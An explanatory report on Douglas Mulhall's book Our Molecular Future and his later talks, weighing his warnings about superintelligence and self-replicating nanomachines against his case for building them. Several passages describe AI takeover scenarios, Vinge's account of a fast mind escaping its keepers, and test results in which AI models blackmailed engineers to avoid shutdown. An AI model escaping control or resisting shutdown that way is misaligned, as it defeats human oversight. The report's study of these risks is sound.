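# Douglas Mulhall on smarter-than-human machines and their dangers in Our Molecular Future

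## The book, its author and the debate it entered

*Our Molecular Future* is a popular book by Douglas Mulhall, a technology journalist and environmental manager, about machines that surpass human beings and the natural disasters those machines might help people survive. Prometheus Books, of Amherst, New York, published it in 2002 with the subtitle *How Nanotechnology, Robotics, Genetics, and Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Our World*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Mulhall expects robots that think, feel and reproduce. He still urges readers to foster the technology, because he sees no other way to withstand massive earthquakes, tsunamis and asteroid collisions.

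Mulhall came to the subject from environmental work. The publisher's biography, reprinted in the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity's bibliography entry for *Our Molecular Future* (2002), describes him as a sustainable development specialist. He had managed scientific institutes that pioneered water recycling and flood prevention, and had written for newspapers, professional journals and magazines, including the *Futurist*. Publishers Weekly adds that he headed an environmental software consultancy. He later co-wrote *The Calcium Bomb*, about a proposed link between "nanobacteria" and common diseases such as heart disease and cancer. In a column for the trade publication *Small Times*, he asked manufacturers to build disassembly into every self-assembled nanotechnology product because, he said, some products already on the market resisted even incineration. Christine Peterson, president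 of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, thought this claim unlikely and asked readers for examples.

This account relies on reviews and summaries of the book rather than its text, and on two later talks for Mulhall's views in his own words. He gave the first at a workshop in Lincoln, Vermont, in July 2005, and its text appeared in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* in 2006. The second, *What Happened to the Committee on Advances in Technology*, dates from 2008 and concerns the use of nanotechnology for good and for harm. The journal's index lists it under 2009 as "Cryonic Enabling Technology and the Bioweapons Risk". The talks are good evidence of what Mulhall thought three and six years after the book came out, but weaker evidence of what he wrote in it.

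### Publication and structure

Sources give different publication dates and page counts for Mulhall's *Our Molecular Future* (2002). Publishers Weekly announced it for April at $28 and 300 pages, while Simon & Schuster's page lists August 1, 2002 and 350 pages. The University of Southern Indiana's catalogue lists 392 pages, with illustrations and a map. The finished book probably has 392 pages, since that matches the count of a reviewer with a copy of the book, who included the appendices, notes and index.

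Mitchell Howe's review, *'Our Molecular Future': Two Books In One* (2004), describes the book's structure in its title. Ten of the 23 chapters concern natural catastrophes, and much of the roughly 90-page Part 2, "Nature's Time Bombs", covers earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis. The rest of the book is a broad survey of new technology. Howe thought that only a discussion of global connectivity and a few visions of nanotechnological defences connected the two halves. In a passage Howe quotes from page 251, which touches on both subjects, Mulhall asks what happens to land prices once owners can put up palatial homes cheaply, and then what happens to real estate if a tsunami leaves the coastline under water.

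Howe wondered why a survey of technology also contained a book about natural disasters, and guessed that the jacket biography explained it. The guess is reasonable, since Mulhall had run flood-prevention institutes and had professional reasons to think about coastal flooding.

### Four technologies and how they connect

Mulhall's four technologies are genetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, in *A Map of the Nanoworld* (2005), a survey of how different groups talked about nanotechnology, credit him with the abbreviation GRAIN for the set, citing a 2003 article in the *Ecologist*. Two rival labels covered much the same technologies. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems used GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics), and the US government used NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). Unlike Joy's label,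 Mulhall's has a separate letter for artificial intelligence.

Mulhall's forecast relies mainly on nanotechnology, which deals with structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres across, a red blood cell about 7,000 and a hydrogen atom about 0.1. Munshi and colleagues note that in 2005 ordinary transistors already contained insulating layers 2 nanometres thick.

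In *Our Molecular Future*, computing power links nanotechnology to thinking robots. The publisher's description, on the Simon & Schuster page, describes revolutions in nanotechnology and robotics that shrink computing to the nanometre scale and raise its power to "almost unimaginable levels". As in the chip industry, smaller components fit in greater numbers into the same space and signals travel shorter distances between them, so a machine of a given size can do more calculations per second. With enough computing power, according to Publishers Weekly's account of the argument, people will soon create robots capable of independent thought, emotional response and reproduction. Mulhall calls them a new species, *Robo sapiens*, and expects humans to have to deal with "robot rights". The publisher says that genetics, robotics and artificial intelligence together may let people transform themselves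 as well as their surroundings.

The step from fast hardware to a thinking machine is the doubtful one. Speed alone does not make a computer think; someone still has to supply the software, or find out how brains manage without it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge acknowledged this difficulty, though he firmly believed that such machines would come. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and so expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described a workshop of August 1992 at which specialists could not agree on how much hardware would equal a brain. Most accepted an estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand.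 Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second minority was right, hardware progress might level off and nothing would ever "wake up".

Publishers Weekly complained of Mulhall's "lack of specificity" about how leaps in computing power would lead to robots with minds, so the objection concerns the substance of his argument as well as its style.

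### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence means an intellect well above the human level, whether or not it is a computer. In his 2005 Terasem lecture, Mulhall said he had in mind artificially intelligent systems, enhanced humans and "variations of both". He expected several levels of superintelligence to exist at once, some of them attached to human brains. Vinge had already defined the category about as broadly, naming four routes to it: computers that become awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

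Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. "Weak superhumanity" would be a humanlike mind running much faster, while "strong superhumanity" would be better in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind sped up until it had lived a thousand years, which it is hard to see producing any human insight.

The singularity is Vinge's name for what follows once greater-than-human intelligence exists. Such minds would drive technical progress faster than humans can, and would create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge added that past this point the old models fail and humans can no longer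 predict what comes next. He said he would be surprised if that point came before 2005 or after 2030. Other writers use the term "singularity" more loosely. The *Ecologist* article that credited Mulhall with GRAIN also quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for whom the singularity is the point at which technology becomes the driving force in human evolution. This report uses the term in Vinge's sense.

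The term "nanotechnology" also covers two different things. Much of what companies sold under that name in the early 2000s was familiar products with finer ingredients, such as cosmetics containing ultrafine clays or plastics reinforced with carbon nanofibres. Munshi and colleagues call this incremental, and contrast it with a "radical" nanotechnology that nobody had yet achieved. The radical kind is molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects to atomic precision with molecular machines. The physicist Richard Feynman outlined the idea in 1959, when he imagined writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, developed it into the concept of molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper and popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The Foresight Institute, one of its advocates, introduces it in *Looking Forward* as a technology that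 "appears destined to replace most of technology as we know it today".

Drexler's scheme centres on the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build things atom by atom, possibly including copies of itself. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything a person could pick up. Copying would solve this problem, since thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion. Publishers Weekly describes Mulhall's domestic version of molecular manufacturing as a desktop fabricator in every home, rather like an ink-jet printer, that makes any three-dimensional object at almost no cost.

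The same doubling underlies the field's best-known fear, the grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating machines escape control and consume the living world. Drexler raised the danger in 1986, and later maintained that the easiest and most efficient manufacturing systems would lack the abilities that runaway replication requires. When Mulhall's book appeared, scientists disagreed about whether assemblers were possible at all. Between 2001 and 2003, Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in print against Drexler that basic physical principles rule them out.

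### The argument Bill Joy had started

By then the debate over whether to build such machines was two years old. In April 2000 Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products may copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them without the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing certain dangerous technologies and pursuing the knowledge behind them. Vinge had already rejected such restraint, writing that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The argument soon spread beyond technologists. A contributor to the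 Foresight Institute's news pages reported an unofficial online debate, hosted by Greenpeace, over Joy's case and relinquishment in general. Mulhall sided with those who wanted to go ahead, for the unusual reason that nature might otherwise kill people first.

### Reception

The reviews were poor. Publishers Weekly found the book repetitive, judged it "more science fiction than science", and allowed only that it was entertaining.

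Howe criticized the book's evidence. He compared the endnotes to an unpurged cache of science headlines from Google News, though he noted that Mulhall had chosen such sources deliberately. Mulhall's introduction to the notes explains that he worked mostly from sources "one step removed" from the scientific journals so that lay readers could follow them up. Howe accepted that scientists had slowed light to a stop and started it again, and that satellites able to repair themselves were in orbit, but he had read the articles behind such claims and thought the omitted circumstances made them much less impressive. He also complained that Mulhall slides into describing the future in the present tense, so that an inattentive reader loses track of which machines exist. He praised the many illustrations and the numerous, subdivided chapters, which make a long book easier to approach.

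This is a serious criticism of the book as a report on the technology of 2002, and its statements about the state of the art need checking. It matters less for Mulhall's argument about what to do if the machines arrive, because that argument depends on their arriving at some point and hardly at all on how well satellites repaired themselves in 2002. Howe separately objected to the weight Mulhall gives to natural catastrophes in that argument.

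The bookseller Tertulia's page for *Our Molecular Future* lists it as a finalist in the science category of the 2003 Independent Publisher Book Awards. Scholars also noticed the book. Munshi and colleagues, including the engineering scientist Akhlesh Lakhtakia, found that social scientists and humanists writing on nanotechnology still had little scholarship to cite in 2005 and relied heavily on journalism and official reports. Their paper cites Mulhall's book as an example of the talk surrounding the field, not as an authority on it. They pair it with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an example of writing about "a dreamland of virtual reality". That description fits Mulhall's book poorly, since ten of its chapters are about disasters.

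## The dangers Mulhall sees in machines that surpass humans

### Robo sapiens and robot rights

Mulhall expects *Robo sapiens*, robots that think, feel and reproduce. Because they reproduce, the word "species" is more than a figure of speech. If robots depend on factories, people can end the line by closing the factories, but a population that builds its own successors may persist whether or not anyone wants it to. Emotion matters more than reproduction for robot rights, because most people would scrap a calculating machine without a thought but might hesitate to scrap one that can suffer.

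Publishers Weekly does not report how Mulhall would settle the matter. James Hughes, a lecturer in public policy who spoke at the same Vermont workshop as Mulhall in July 2005, offered one way. In a talk that Terasem Movement printed alongside Mulhall's, Hughes argued that citizenship should depend on personhood, by which he meant having interests over time and an experience of selfhood. He traced the idea to the philosopher John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being. A robot with its own thoughts and feelings would pass this test. Hughes said that great apes meet many of the criteria, while a brain-dead human could fail them. The test is hard to apply to a machine because a system built to imitate emotion may behave much like one that has it.

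Rights would also make control harder. If *Robo sapiens* had a right to life and liberty, nobody could switch off or lock up a robot merely as a precaution.

### How humans lose control

In his 2005 lecture, Mulhall explained how people might lose control of such beings. He began by predicting that superintelligence would arrive in the next 25 to 35 years, sooner than scientists or the public realised, and would bring both the biggest benefit and the biggest risk of the posthuman era.

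Its arrival would leave ordinary humans on what Mulhall called the second rung. He said some people would inevitably end up there because the six billion then alive could not all raise their mental and physical capacities at once.

Mulhall compared humans surpassed by superintelligent beings to monkeys, which can imitate people and relate to them but have no concept of how people think. Humans would probably not know what the superintelligent beings were thinking, how they communicated, or what they were doing to humans and why. He added that monkeys had unwittingly contributed the DNA that led to *Homo sapiens*, and might have reconsidered if they had known how humans would treat them.

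Mulhall said that humans would have "no capacity to influence whatsoever" the beings that judged them, but he gave no argument in his lecture for so strong a claim. Failing to understand someone doesn't rule out influencing them. A dog can get its owner to take it for a walk with little idea of what the owner is thinking.

In 1993, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to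 leave and that the masters never pause it, but it explains why even a humanlike mind could be hard to confine if it ran fast enough.

Mulhall thought that how superintelligent beings used their power would depend on their ethics. If nobody managed to program ethics into them, they might treat humans "just as we treated the Incas and many animal species", whether deliberately or without noticing. He imagined leaders held for ransom, and people living in cages or in ecosystems reserved for them. He also expected these beings to judge humans for their history, including their dependence on oil, their mass slaughter of animals, and a medical system that waits until an illness is out of hand. They might then decide to get rid of humanity, so he called unfriendly artificial intelligence "the most daunting challenge". He wanted people to improve their record before such beings appeared.

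This part of the argument conflicts with the monkey comparison. If humans cannot have any idea what a superintelligence thinks, they cannot know that it will disapprove of oil. Many people were already making Mulhall's charges in 2005, but a mind as far from humans as humans are from monkeys might have no opinion on any of them.

Mulhall also expected several superintelligences to exist together. Some might be friendly and others not, and they might go to war with each other and with humans. In an earlier radio interview with Art Bell, he contrasted a "Borg" future of total control over everyone with one in which the human species rapidly branches into different combinations of human and artificial intelligence, according to the Art Bell Archive's programme description, *February 26, 2005* (2005). The lecture follows the branching version, which may not be the worse one for ordinary people,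 because rival superintelligences could hold one another in check and a friendly one might protect humans. But humans would be badly placed in a war between superintelligences they could neither understand nor influence.

### Testing the two analogies

The monkey comparison is about a gap in understanding. It is biologically imprecise, since living monkeys are humanity's cousins, not its ancestors. It suits what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind than a human one, but fits badly if the superintelligence is a person with a faster or larger memory, whose thoughts might still make sense to other people.

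The comparison also omits the important fact that people will build superintelligent machines on purpose, whereas no ape set out to make a human. Vinge thought the event was unavoidable if it was possible, but he still insisted that "we are the initiators" and are free to set initial conditions that lead to less harmful results.

The Incas and the Spaniards were equally intelligent. Mulhall took his account of the conquest from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and attributed it to weapons, new construction technologies and diseases to which the settlers were immune. He overstated when he said the settlers "completely erased" the civilisations they found, since millions of people in the Andes still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca state. But the example does show that an advantage in equipment and immunity can decide the fate of a continent within decades, so a superintelligence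 could be dangerous even if humans were able to understand it.

The conquistadors wanted gold, land and power, but a machine need not want any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on artificial intelligence, had made this point four years before the lecture, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He traced stories of war between humans and AIs to the social instincts of the people who tell them. He thought selfishness was a product of evolution, so a designed mind might lack it.

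A machine could kill everyone without being ambitious or hostile. Yudkowsky discusses a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it converts the entire solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The AI pursues the goal it was given but lacks the human judgement to know when to stop. Yudkowsky hoped that builders could give an AI a full understanding of that judgement.

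Mulhall applied the Inca analogy to both machines and enhanced humans. Disease is the better model for machines, because the settlers' germs killed people without anyone intending it. The conquistadors are a better model for enhanced humans, who would keep human motives. Vinge shared this worry about enhanced humans, writing that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

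### Had nobody discussed the second rung?

Mulhall told his audience that no one had confronted the possibility of something suddenly standing above humanity. He said the idea was "not found anywhere in posthumanism literature", then added more cautiously that it had not received much discussion.

Vinge had earlier written that intelligent machines would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He named extinction as one possible outcome, then illustrated scarier possibilities by asking readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought the best that unaltered people could hope for was benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of still being in charge.

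Yudkowsky's 2001 work discusses, at nearly book length, how to make AIs benefit humans even when they have advanced far beyond the human level. He told designers to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, and rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction on Ray Kurzweil's website, had already used Mulhall's term, calling hostile AIs "unFriendly" four years before the lecture.

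Mulhall had probably come across Vinge's ideas. *Douglas Mulhall's Our Molecular Future* (2025), a blog summary of the book, describes the singularity as central to his discussion and credits Vinge with popularising it. On the day of Mulhall's lecture, Hughes asked the same workshop how unenhanced humans and posthumans could live together without a civil war.

Mulhall could more easily have defended a narrower claim, that others had paid less attention to how people should prepare to be surpassed by machines. Vinge wrote only a sentence or two about the people left behind, and Yudkowsky concentrated on the machine's design. Mulhall deserves some credit for raising the question, although Hughes was asking much the same thing at the same retreat.

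### Self-replicating machines

Machines far simpler than *Robo sapiens* could be dangerous if they copied themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation Drexler used to introduce the problem in 1986. He estimated that a replicating assembler would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. A machine that places a million atoms per second would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), roughly as long as a bacterium takes.

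Ten hours contain 36 of these periods. Each copy also starts copying, so the population doubles 36 times, to about 69 billion (2³⁶). The original machine alone would make only 36 copies. Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day.

Drexler was describing a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals that supply its materials and energy, so it would stop multiplying when they ran out. Grey goo requires a much more capable machine, one that can operate in the open and feed on whatever organisms it meets. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000), then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, worked out what would limit such a machine. He started with one that copies itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants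 could consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, just over two hours.

Travel time and a shortage of sulphur would slow replicators down. Drifting on the wind at ten metres per second, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, although an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Existing designs for such machines contained roughly 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent, so waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

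Waste heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of new machinery would release about 100 megajoules. By his figures, replicators that finished the job in roughly three weeks would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which would boil living things and stop the replicators from using chemistry in solution. To keep the warming to about 4°C, near the level climatologists would detect immediately, they would need around 20 months.

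Because grey goo would give off heat as it multiplied, it could spread quickly or stay hidden, but not both. Freitas's reassurance depends on somebody watching for the warming and having defences ready, and on the machines wasting energy as heat. If they released a thousandth as much heat, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, though he knew of no design that efficient. He thought an accident highly unlikely, because a machine that could eat all kinds of living matter would take long and deliberate effort to develop. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) went further and put the risk of accidental grey goo at zero, but conceded that the laws of physics do not appear to rule out such systems.

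Mulhall himself used Freitas's work in the year the book appeared. According to the description on the Art Bell Archive's *July 10, 2002* (2002) page, he told Bell that replicators could in theory consume the world in weeks, then gave Freitas's counterargument that the living environment would resist them. That resistance is one of the weaker limits in Freitas's paper. He estimated that natural regrowth could make up for losses of between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year, which would defeat only very slow replicators.

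A year later Mulhall argued that nature evolves a counterbalance to every runaway monster, according to the Art Bell Archive's *September 28, 2003* (2003) page. But natural selection would have to produce this counterbalance within months, from organisms the replicators were already eating. He also cited Kurzweil's view that technology will develop an ecology of its own. This idea is more promising, provided people build the defensive part of that ecology in time.

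### Which danger worried him most

By February 2005 Mulhall had apparently stopped worrying about grey goo. Coast to Coast AM's *Nanotechnology* (2005), the broadcaster's summary of that month's interview, reports that he considered the scenario "not feasible". According to the Art Bell Archive's summary of the same programme, he saw economic disruption as the greater danger. He thought desktop manufacturing could end the scarcity of most physical goods and make whole industries obsolete overnight, which might destabilise economies built on mining and mass production. Coast to Coast AM does not mention this ranking and emphasises engineered viruses, which he said "pose one of the greatest risks" because a few people with fairly primitive equipment can make them.

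Both pages are short descriptions, not transcripts, of a programme that ran for nearly three hours. Mulhall may well have ranked economic disruption above runaway nanobots, but there is little evidence that he did.

Five months later he called unfriendly AI the most daunting challenge. The two statements are compatible if the February ranking covered only the dangers of molecular manufacturing, as the archive's wording suggests. His dates would also fit, since he expected assemblers and the economic shock from them about a decade or more before superintelligence.

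Mulhall mentioned engineered germs in nearly everything he said on the subject. In the lecture he named them, together with intelligence, as the guns, germs and steel of the future. By 2008 they had become his main topic. He warned then that very small groups could develop dangerous nanotechnologies in secret, whereas nuclear weapons require a huge infrastructure and emit radiation that others can track. He complained that neither the public nor politicians felt any urgency about it. His emphasis seems to have varied with the occasion, and the lecture is the best evidence that he put superintelligence first, because he ranks the dangers there in his own words.

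### His forecasts in 2026

Mulhall's date for superintelligence still looks plausible. The 2005 lecture implies 2030 to 2040, and according to the Art Bell Archive, he discussed in 2002 the possibility that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2030. In "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months, a little earlier than Mulhall's range.

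In the February 2005 interview, Mulhall reportedly expected assemblers to work within fifteen to twenty years, or between 2020 and 2025. That forecast failed, since nobody has built a machine that assembles arbitrary objects atom by atom. He pointed out that nature already has an early version of an assembler in the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, but ribosomes make only proteins.

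In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) found that the field is still at an early stage and largely confined to specialised uses. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes, gears and rotors, and can make logic gates by manipulating a silicon surface at the atomic level. Building objects of everyday size from such parts remains a huge barrier, because every increase in scale adds places where the process can fail. The review concludes that practical work has gone in a completely different direction from the self-replicating nanobots of the older literature.

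Events have therefore reversed the order Mulhall expected. His loss-of-control argument has become more pressing even without assemblers. The dangers that depend on assemblers, grey goo and the sudden collapse of manufacturing he reportedly feared, look more distant than they did in 2005. AI could bring them closer again, since Shvydun and colleagues expect it to play a crucial part in designing atomically precise systems.

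## Why Mulhall would go ahead, and the safeguards he proposes

### The argument from natural disasters

Mulhall wanted to build these machines despite their dangers because he thought nature was the more pressing threat. Reviews of the book and the publisher's description support this reconstruction of his argument:

1. Extreme natural disasters recur more often than people assume.
2. Only molecular technologies could protect people from the worst of them.
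3. Developing those technologies is less dangerous than facing the disasters without them.

Therefore people should develop the technologies and accept the risks.

The claim about recurrence appears in Simon & Schuster's description, which presents natural extremes as part of a cycle, "recurring more often than we've thought possible". The claim that nothing else would work comes from Publishers Weekly, which reports that he ranked such disasters as the most pressing threats to the species. Neither source spells out the comparison of dangers, but the conclusion depends on it. Mulhall was more tentative in an article for the *Futurist*. In a passage that Coast to Coast AM quotes, he wrote that the reason to proceed with such risky technologies may be to "win the race against nature's next onslaught", whether that is a sudden change of climate, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid.

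Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes the general form of this choice as one between using a technology that might destroy civilisation and suffering through life without it. Mulhall's version is harsher because going without the technology might also be fatal.

Many of the defences he had in mind are fairly tame. In "Preparing for Armageddon", another *Futurist* article, he wrote that GRAIN technologies would help people adapt to environmental extremes. The Foresight Institute's *coping with our extreme environment*, a short notice of the article, mentions fast escape vehicles, ambitious engineering, teams of robot workers, products that do not harm the environment, and even "disaster-proof people". Escape vehicles and robot workers need neither self-replicating machines nor smarter-than-human minds, so the disaster argument can support building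 them without supporting *Robo sapiens*. Mulhall could answer that the technologies converge, so a society able to build one will soon be able to build the others.

The word "only" is also too strong for asteroids. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity might end, Bostrom (2002) thought that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers spotted it in time. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Mulhall has a better case on volcanoes. An article on OUPblog dismisses the idea of drilling a borehole to relieve an impending super-eruption, and adds that nobody can predict earthquakes or stop a ten-kilometre comet. It also argues that people can choose to prevent man-made catastrophes but not the worst natural ones. That would favour Mulhall's priorities if humanity made its choices collectively,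 but his own warnings about small groups working in secret are a good reason to think it does not.

### Nanobots against a Californian eruption

The book's most ambitious rescue takes place in California, where, in Howe's summary, a mega-eruption threatens to bring earthquakes, tsunamis and a stifling plume of dust. Self-replicating nanobots multiply by the trillions throughout the Earth's crust, oceans and atmosphere, feeding on the molecules there, and turn the eruption into a "dud". California is a reasonable setting because Long Valley, in the east of the state, had an eruption on this scale about 760,000 years ago.

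The rescue requires very dangerous machines. Bostrom lists four ways to prevent an accident with nanobots: avoid self-replication, make them depend on a rare chemical not found in the wild, confine them to sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Mulhall's nanobots replicate, live on common molecules and operate in the open, so only the protection against mutation remains. Freitas and Merkle describe two further designs that almost eliminate the chance of replication outside a controlled setting. The machines depend either on control signals from outside or on a "vitamin", an ingredient that only their operators supply. Both would be hard to deliver through kilometres of rock. Waste heat, which Freitas identified as a limit on grey goo, would also slow Mulhall's nanobots, so they would probably have to start work long before the eruption.

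Howe accepted that engineers might make such a scheme safe, and that if any emergency justified it, this one would. He worried more about the society that could carry it out. Where self-replicating nanotechnology is commonplace, many people could introduce a flaw into a design through carelessness or malice, and a single flaw could turn a replicator into "a fatal cancer of the biosphere". This is a strong objection, because the eruption may be thousands of years away, while the flaw could appear in any year after the technology spreads.

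### How likely is a natural extinction?

Howe also accused Mulhall of ignoring his own source. Mulhall opens the part of the book on natural disasters by citing Bostrom's ranking of extinction risks, then spends much of the next 90 pages on earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis, which are not in the ranking. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, and Howe says the book gives that danger hardly any space. Of the eleven risks, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, natural disease ninth, and asteroid or comet impacts tenth. He left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely to end humanity. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm result, so the ranking alone cannot settle whether Mulhall emphasized the wrong dangers.

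Later work supports his low ranking of natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural extinction had a constant chance *r* each year, the chance of surviving *T* years would be (1 − *r*)^*T*, so a high *r* would make humanity's survival so far extremely unlikely. The chance of extinction within a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)^100, or about 100*r* when *r* is small.

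| Annual limit given by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Chance of surviving so far at that rate | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 ("almost guaranteed" to be lower) | about 1 in 1.6 million over 200,000 years | 0.71%, or 1 in 140 |
| 1 in 87,000 (likely to be lower) | about 1 in 10 over 200,000 years | 0.11%, or 1 in 870 |
| 1 in 870,000 (likely to be lower, using the genus *Homo*) | about 1 in 10 over two million years | 0.011%, or 1 in 8,700 |

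These are upper limits, and the true risk may be much lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the limits are unlikely to be affected by survivorship bias, which arises because nobody would be around to estimate the risk if humanity had died out.

If molecular technology removed every natural threat to human survival, it would lower the chance of extinction by at most 1 in 870 per century, based on the middle row. If the technology were more likely than that to kill everyone, building it for this purpose would make extinction more likely. Few people who take grey goo or unfriendly AI seriously, as Mulhall did, would put the danger that low.

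Mulhall's best reply is that a disaster can be appalling without causing extinction. Prospect's *Catastrophe watch* warned after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 that far more lethal geophysical events were coming, including much larger ocean-wide tsunamis. The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is little comfort, because for most of that time people lived in small foraging groups, without coastal cities or a food supply that a few years of volcanic haze could ruin.

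To see how much difference this could make, suppose that a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a 1 per cent chance of happening each century. The expected loss is then 0.1 per cent of humanity. Adding it to the extinction risk in the middle row raises the total from 0.11 to about 0.21 per cent, which would roughly double the danger that a perfect defence could carry and still be worth having. This calculation is generous to Mulhall because it counts only people alive at the time, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Regional disasters are therefore a poor reason to release replicators into the crust, though they are a good reason to build warning systems, escape vehicles and stronger houses.

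### Programming ethics into superintelligent beings

In the 2005 lecture that Terasem Movement published, Mulhall asked whether there was any way to program ethics into superintelligent beings. He warned that people might end up "on the garbage pile" without such programming, but he didn't suggest a method for it.

Developers now have a partial one, though it relies mostly on training rather than on rules written into a program. In earlier tests, AI models facing fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Teaching Claude Why* by training older versions of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow,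 and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

That last result is worrying because a machine can do well on a test without having acquired the values the test is supposed to measure. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before teaching models by example, they trained them on documents about a specification, which is a statement of how a model should behave. Two models then given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification.

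Superintelligence would make this weakness much more serious, since it would act in situations nobody had tested or perhaps even imagined. Such training also wouldn't help with enhanced humans, whom Mulhall counted as superintelligent too, because they would start with whatever ethics they already had.

### Making humanity worth keeping

Mulhall also proposed that people improve their own conduct to show superior beings that humans are "actually worth keeping around". He thought incremental change would be too slow, and wanted to replace oil, replace animal protein as a major food source, and eradicate the worst diseases.

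To replace oil, Mulhall relied on solar power, especially a thin solar film being developed by Nanosolar, a Silicon Valley company. Citing news reports, he said that its cells were about five times more efficient and cheaper than any on the market. If he meant the share of sunlight that a cell turns into electricity, this was impossible for an ordinary cell with a single light-absorbing layer. Commercial panels then managed roughly 15 per cent, and five times that is 75 per cent, more than double the theoretical limit of about 33 per cent for such a cell. Howe had complained that the book passed on headlines in much this way. Nanosolar closed in 2013, but conventional silicon panels have become so cheap that replacing fossil fuels in electricity generation looks far more feasible than it did in 2005. Mulhall also hoped that people would grow meat without slaughtering animals, and companies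 have sold small amounts of such meat since 2020.

A superintelligence with no moral concern for people would have no reason to spare them for giving up oil, and one with a secure concern for their welfare would protect them either way. Good conduct would matter only to a machine that had moral standards, applied them to humanity as a whole, and was willing to get rid of those who failed. Mulhall did not explain why a superintelligence would be like that, or why it would blame people for what their ancestors did.

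The proposal makes more sense for enhanced humans, who would come from the same societies as everyone else and might well judge their neighbours by familiar standards. Human conduct could also influence machines in a way Mulhall did not mention. AI models learn from what people write, and Kutasov and colleagues found that even stories about well-behaved AIs improved a model's conduct. A civilisation that treats weaker creatures decently would leave better examples in its books and records. But this would help by shaping the machine's values during training, long before it judged anyone.

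### The disease plan and nanobacteria

In the lecture, Mulhall said he ended *Our Molecular Future* by asking what people should focus the new technologies on, and concluding that they should seek the greatest benefit for the most people in the shortest time.

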